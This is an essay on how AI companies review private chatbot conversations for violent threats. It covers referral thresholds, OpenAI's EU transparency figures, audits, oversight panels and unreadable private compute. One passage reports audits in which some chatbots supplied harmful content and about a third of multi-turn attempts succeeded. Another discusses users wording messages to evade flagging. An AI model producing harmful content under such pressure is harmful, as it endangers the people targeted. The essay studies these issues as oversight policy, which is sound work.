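Social media companies can blur an image or show it in grey to make it less upsetting for moderators, but a safety reviewer at an AI company has to read a conversation to judge it. Shorter shifts, counselling and the right to skip a case would be easier to apply to AI safety review, and the company could publish its rules on all three without revealing anything about a user.

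### What is different about a chatbot

Social networks can rely partly on their users to find dangerous people, since someone who receives a threat on Instagram can report it. AI companies have to rely on software that scans private conversations. When the warehouse worker in the earlier example tells ChatGPT that he has found someone to take his dog, nobody else sees the message. Outsiders can report violations to OpenAI, which promises to tell them "as appropriate" whether it acted, but most of what they can report is public, such as a shared chat or a post in its forum.

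Conversations with chatbots are more intimate than most social media posts. In interviews for Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, researchers repeatedly heard that people turn to general chatbots when they are alone and often emotionally vulnerable. People usually write posts for an audience and leave out what they don't want others to know.

AI companies have a reason not to copy Facebook's approach to suicide. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* points out that some people avoid the 988 crisis line because they think it might send the police, even though the line treats that as a last resort. Friends can also see a suicidal post on Facebook and respond themselves, so its author has more than one chance of getting help.

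A social network moderates posts that its users write, but an AI company's own model writes half of each chatbot conversation, and that half may be the more dangerous one. A reviewer who opens a chat about poison may find that the user asked a vague question and the model supplied the dose. She then has evidence against her employer as well as the user. An AI company should therefore record what it did about the user separately from what it did about the model, and a different team should handle problems with the model.

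Outsiders rarely see any of this. A journalist who suspects that Facebook tolerates threats can search for some and report them, but can't search other people's ChatGPT histories.

| Practice | Social media | AI chatbots | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rules | Detailed | Detailed on what users may ask for, brief or missing on police referrals | Yes |
| Reports by other users | A main source of cases | Uncommon, because others seldom see the chat | Only for shared or public material |
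| Reasons for a penalty | Required in the EU | OpenAI "may" give them | Yes, unless they would warn a suspect |
| Appeals | To the company, then often to an outside body | Mainly to the company | Yes for bans, but an appeal can't undo a police visit |
| Police referral | For credible threats to life | Similar at OpenAI, no published threshold at Anthropic | Yes, though reviewers have less evidence of intent |
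| Shared hashes | Abuse images and terrorist videos | Uploaded files | Yes for files, no for conversations |
| Enforcement figures | Removals, reversals and estimates of what moderators missed | Some counts of reports, bans and referrals | Yes for counts, hardly for misses |

Hashes work because people upload the same file repeatedly, but two people planning attacks will almost never type the same conversation. AI companies could instead share the details of users they banned as dangerous, which might have helped in the Tumbler Ridge case if the shooter had moved to a competitor. But a novelist whom one company wrongly banned could then lose access to every chatbot, and might not know which company had made the mistake.

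Estimates of what moderators missed are the hardest figures for AI companies to copy. Meta's staff label a random sample of what users see and calculate the share that breaks the rules. In the third quarter of 2020, Facebook estimated that about 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. In the earlier worked example, only one conversation in a million contained a real plan. To find ten such plans, reviewers would have to read ten million private conversations, which would take more than 830,000 hours at five minutes each.

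### OpenAI's figures for Europe

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* introduces the company's moderation figures for EU users in 2025. The figures cover ChatGPT and its search function, custom chatbots called GPTs, the Sora video generator and a developer forum. OpenAI publishes them in spreadsheets that follow a standard EU template, and it must keep the spreadsheets online for at least five years.

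OpenAI received no orders under the Act from EU governments that year. It counts requests for user data separately, so European police forces may still have made some.

Some of the other figures are easy to misread. OpenAI counts a warning as a suspension, so a user counted as suspended may not have been locked out of ChatGPT. If OpenAI removes an item and also closes the account, it counts two actions.

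The response times can also be misleading. For each broad category, such as the protection of minors, OpenAI calculates the median time for each type of violation and then reports the median of those medians, regardless of how many cases each type contains. Suppose a category has three types, with a median response time of 90 hours for 9,000 reports of the first, two hours for ten reports of the second and one hour for five reports of the third. OpenAI would publish a figure of two hours, even though about half of all the reports took at least 90 hours.

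The Act also requires companies to report how accurate their moderation software is, but an average across spam, copyright and threats would be a poor guide to its accuracy on threats. The Act's reporting rules don't require companies to count the users they reported to the police or the chats that a person read and then cleared, so OpenAI could complete the template correctly without including either number.

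### The report promised for 2027

OpenAI's Community Safety Report could fill some of these gaps. The company has promised to explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence, and to assess "the effectiveness of our safeguards". Rijo notes that it has committed to sharing "meaningful findings", which lets OpenAI decide what is meaningful. It has not promised to publish how many chats ChatGPT ends automatically or how often its age-estimation software is wrong.

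Even a sparse first edition in early 2027 would be useful if OpenAI keeps the same measures afterwards, because readers could see whether referrals rise or fall. But OpenAI might change the measures if they become embarrassing. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, which appears on the website of Virginia's legislative services, concludes that AI companies have not shown "sufficient commitment to confirming safety on a voluntary basis", and that legislation should close the information gap between them, the public and independent researchers. A law could at least specify what each company counts, as the EU template does.

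### What a banned user can do

A banned ChatGPT user in Texas can email OpenAI to ask it to reconsider, while a user in France may have more options. In its EU letter, OpenAI acknowledges that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the Act's complaint procedure and mentions settlement by outside dispute bodies. Lawmakers wrote these rights for platforms that spread users' content to the public, so they fit a banned GPT or forum post better than an account closed over a private chat.

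An appeal does nothing for someone whose chats a reviewer read and cleared, or for someone who has already had police at the door.

European privacy law may help those users. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a request from an employee of a Finnish bank, Pankki S, who was also a customer and had learned that colleagues had looked at his account. The court held that customers can ask when and why someone consulted their data, but normally not which employee did. By the same reasoning, a ChatGPT user in Helsinki could ask OpenAI for the dates and purposes of any human access to her chats. OpenAI might refuse during a police investigation. If it agreed, she would learn more from its internal access logs than any user can from its policies.

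### What researchers outside the companies can find out

On 23 November 2026, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published *AI Accomplices? How Three Chatbot Developers Approach Violent Content*. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor at George Washington University, wrote it with Michael Moreno, who used to work there. According to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, they examined what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta tell the public. A related entry in a research archive has a blunter title, *The Illusion of AI Responsibility and Violent Content*, which suggests that their verdict was unfavourable.

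This method can show that a company has not published a rule, but not that it has no rule. Anthropic's staff may follow a detailed manual that outsiders have never seen. The three companies also differ in how much of their models' use they could review. Meta has released models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, that people can run on their own computers without sending Meta their conversations.

Brinsa complains more specifically that Anthropic explains in its policies what it may do, but not who does it, how fast or against what threshold. He is slightly unfair about the "who", since Anthropic does specify which team may open a chat for safety review, though not who decides to call the police.

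In an earlier paper, *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?*, Moreno and Aaronson (2025) compared companies' promises with their products. They read company websites and technical documents, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and found "significant gaps". In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) suggest that this is partly because responsibility is spread among executives and system designers. Police referrals have this problem too. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the Tumbler Ridge shooter, yet the public still doesn't know which manager made the decision.

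Other researchers test the chatbots directly. Jankowicz reports that the Christchurch Call's foundation tested 11 of them to see whether they would encourage a user with a grievance towards violence. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested four chatbots with the same request in May and June 2026. Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version of the request, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it started, and ChatGPT fell in between. In longer conversations with the four chatbots, about a third of attempts to get harmful content succeeded.

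Such tests are good evidence of how a model will respond, but they reveal almost nothing about human review because a tester can't see whether anyone read the conversation. The Youth AI Safety Institute got around this by testing parental alerts, which are sent outside the company, where a tester can check them. Testing police referrals this way would be unethical, since a successful test would send officers to a house for no reason.

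### Publishing thresholds, outcomes and error rates

If a company published its referral criteria in full, outsiders could judge whether it treats similar users alike. Anthropic, for example, would have to say whether it applies the same test to a threat against its chief executive as to a threat against someone's ex-wife.

*Between 988 and 911*, a report listed by the Social Science Research Council, proposes that a person review each case and that companies refer threats of serious violence that are "credible, specific, and imminent". Companies would keep their discretion over troubling conversations that are not clearly illegal, and the 988 line could support people in crisis. This threshold for referral is stricter than OpenAI's current rule, which does not require specifics. It would protect more people who are only venting, but it might also have excluded the Tumbler Ridge shooter,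 because OpenAI found no imminent plan in the shooter's June 2025 conversations.

The usual objection to publishing criteria is that dangerous people will word their messages to avoid being flagged. Facebook published its criteria in 2018 despite that risk. A company can reduce the risk by publishing the factors its investigators weigh, such as a named target or access to a gun, while keeping the classifier's cut-off score secret. Someone careful enough to study the criteria could also plan an attack with a model on their own computer instead. The more serious drawback is that some users would read the criteria and stop confiding in the chatbot, though others may already be staying silent because they imagine the rules are harsher than they are.

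Publishing outcomes would take more work, because companies often don't learn what the police found. They could send a short form with each referral, asking whether officers found a weapon, got the person help, made an arrest or found no danger. Police forces might object to the paperwork or to disclosing open investigations. Small numbers could also identify people. If OpenAI reported a single referral in Iceland, people there might guess who it was, so it would have to combine the figures for small countries.

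Publishing an arrest rate could also distort a company's decisions. If newspapers ranked companies by the share of referrals that led to arrests, a company could most easily improve its ranking by reporting only the most obvious cases. Companies should therefore publish the arrest rate with an estimate of missed cases, based on test conversations hidden among the real ones.

Political pressure on AI companies comes mainly from people who want stronger safeguards against violence. US prosecutors from a coalition called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to AI companies in December 2026. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that they cited suicides in Florida and Texas as well as the Canadian shooting. People whom companies wrongly reported to the police have no such coalition, and many would prefer that nobody knew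 about the police visit. This is a good reason to require companies by law to disclose figures on mistaken referrals.

### Independent audits

An auditor could reread every violence referral that OpenAI made in the third quarter of 2026. At an hour each, 200 cases would take one person five weeks. The auditor could also look for patterns, such as reviewers who report users writing in Arabic more readily than users writing in English.

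Cases that reviewers dismissed are harder to audit because there are far more of them. Suppose a company dismisses 100,000 cases in a quarter, and an auditor rereads a random 300 without finding one that should have been referred. The auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the dismissals were wrong, but that still allows for almost 1,000 mistakes. Rereading 3,000 cases without finding a mistake would lower that limit to about 100, and an auditor could do better still by concentrating on cases that reviewers disagreed on.

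A separate audit of access logs would check whether employees opened chats they had no reason to open. The two audits need people with different expertise. A psychologist who assesses threats for a living can tell whether it was reasonable to dismiss a flagged chat, but may not notice that an engineer has been reading the chats of someone he knows.

The Digital Services Act already makes the largest platforms pay for an independent audit every year. The cost would be minor for an AI company, which would worry more that lawyers for a victim's family could demand the auditor's findings. Users might object to another stranger seeing their conversations, but a company can partly address this by masking names and having auditors work on its premises.

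Some critics distrust outside auditors. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares proposals to put outside safety evaluators inside AI companies with what it calls the censorship industry of the social media era. It argues that a partisan group of experts is using government ties and media pressure to gain control over the technology. The article is about people who evaluate models, but people who read private chats would raise greater concern, particularly if a government chose or paid them. A narrow mandate would help, because an auditor who checks whether the company followed its own published rules has much less power than one who decides what those rules should be.

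### A panel for hard cases

An outside panel could decide cases on which a company's staff disagree. It would have been useful at OpenAI in June 2025, when employees wanted to call the police, managers refused, and the employees had nobody higher to appeal to. The panel could also take over reviewing threats against the company itself.

Meta's Oversight Board is a poor model for urgent cases because it usually takes weeks or months to reach a decision. A panel on violence would need members on call at night who could read a file in an hour. They would probably be threat assessors, psychiatrists and lawyers, and several companies could share them to spread the cost. The panel could also meet every few months to review closed cases and propose changes to the criteria.

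A panel also depends on what the company tells it. In the Trump case, the Oversight Board asked Facebook 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven. A panel that sees only the excerpts an AI company has picked will tend to agree with the company. The panel should be able to read the whole conversation, including the model's replies.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced an eight-member expert council on well-being. The council gives advice, but OpenAI remains responsible for the decisions. A company can accept an advisory panel more easily than a binding one because the company can ignore advice that is expensive or embarrassing. A binding panel would be more useful to users, but executives might object that they would still face the lawsuits if the panel got a decision wrong. Foundation for Freedom Online would presumably object to both kinds of panel.

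### Chatbots that the company cannot read

A company could also give up its ability to read conversations. The simplest way is to let people download a model and run it at home, but the most capable models need far more computing power than a laptop has.

Apple introduced another approach, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Before the phone sends a request, the server must prove which software it is running, using a key built into its hardware. The phone checks this against a public list of approved software and, if it matches, encrypts the request so that only that server can decrypt it. After replying, the server deletes the request and the reply. Apple's administrators cannot see either one during processing, and outside researchers can inspect the software. Users still have to trust that the hardware has no flaw that would give someone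 access to their data.

If ChatGPT worked like this, contractors could not rate people's chats, an employee could not look up an ex-girlfriend's chats, and OpenAI would have nothing to hand over to a court. This would prevent more misuse than any other proposal. It would also end safety review, so nobody at OpenAI could have read the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages or argued about them.

Encrypted messengers have a partial solution to the same problem. If someone on WhatsApp receives a threat and reports it, the app sends WhatsApp readable copies of the last few messages. This depends on having another person in the conversation, and in a chatbot conversation only the chatbot could report the user.

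A classifier inside the protected server could release a conversation to human reviewers only if it scored above a very high threshold. With the strict setting from the earlier example, reviewers would read about 1,060 of 100 million conversations and have no way to open the rest. But Apple's experience suggests that users may not accept this. In 2021, it announced software that would check photos on people's phones against known child abuse images before the photos were uploaded to its cloud. Security researchers warned that governments would demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan the next year.

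A milder version would keep the conversation private and let the model respond without human review. The model could refuse to help, give a helpline number or message a contact the user had chosen in advance. This would suit self-harm better than violence, because someone planning to attack others is unlikely to choose a contact who would stop them.

Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wants people to review high-risk conversations about firearms, which would be impossible if companies could not read any chats. AI companies also object that they could not train on the chats or look for misuse spread over many requests. A company could offer a version it cannot read for ordinary questions and keep its strongest cyber and biology capabilities for a version it can monitor. Someone asking about a lump or a divorce would lose little by using the weaker, unreadable version, but so would someone planning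 a shooting, because that doesn't require a very capable model.
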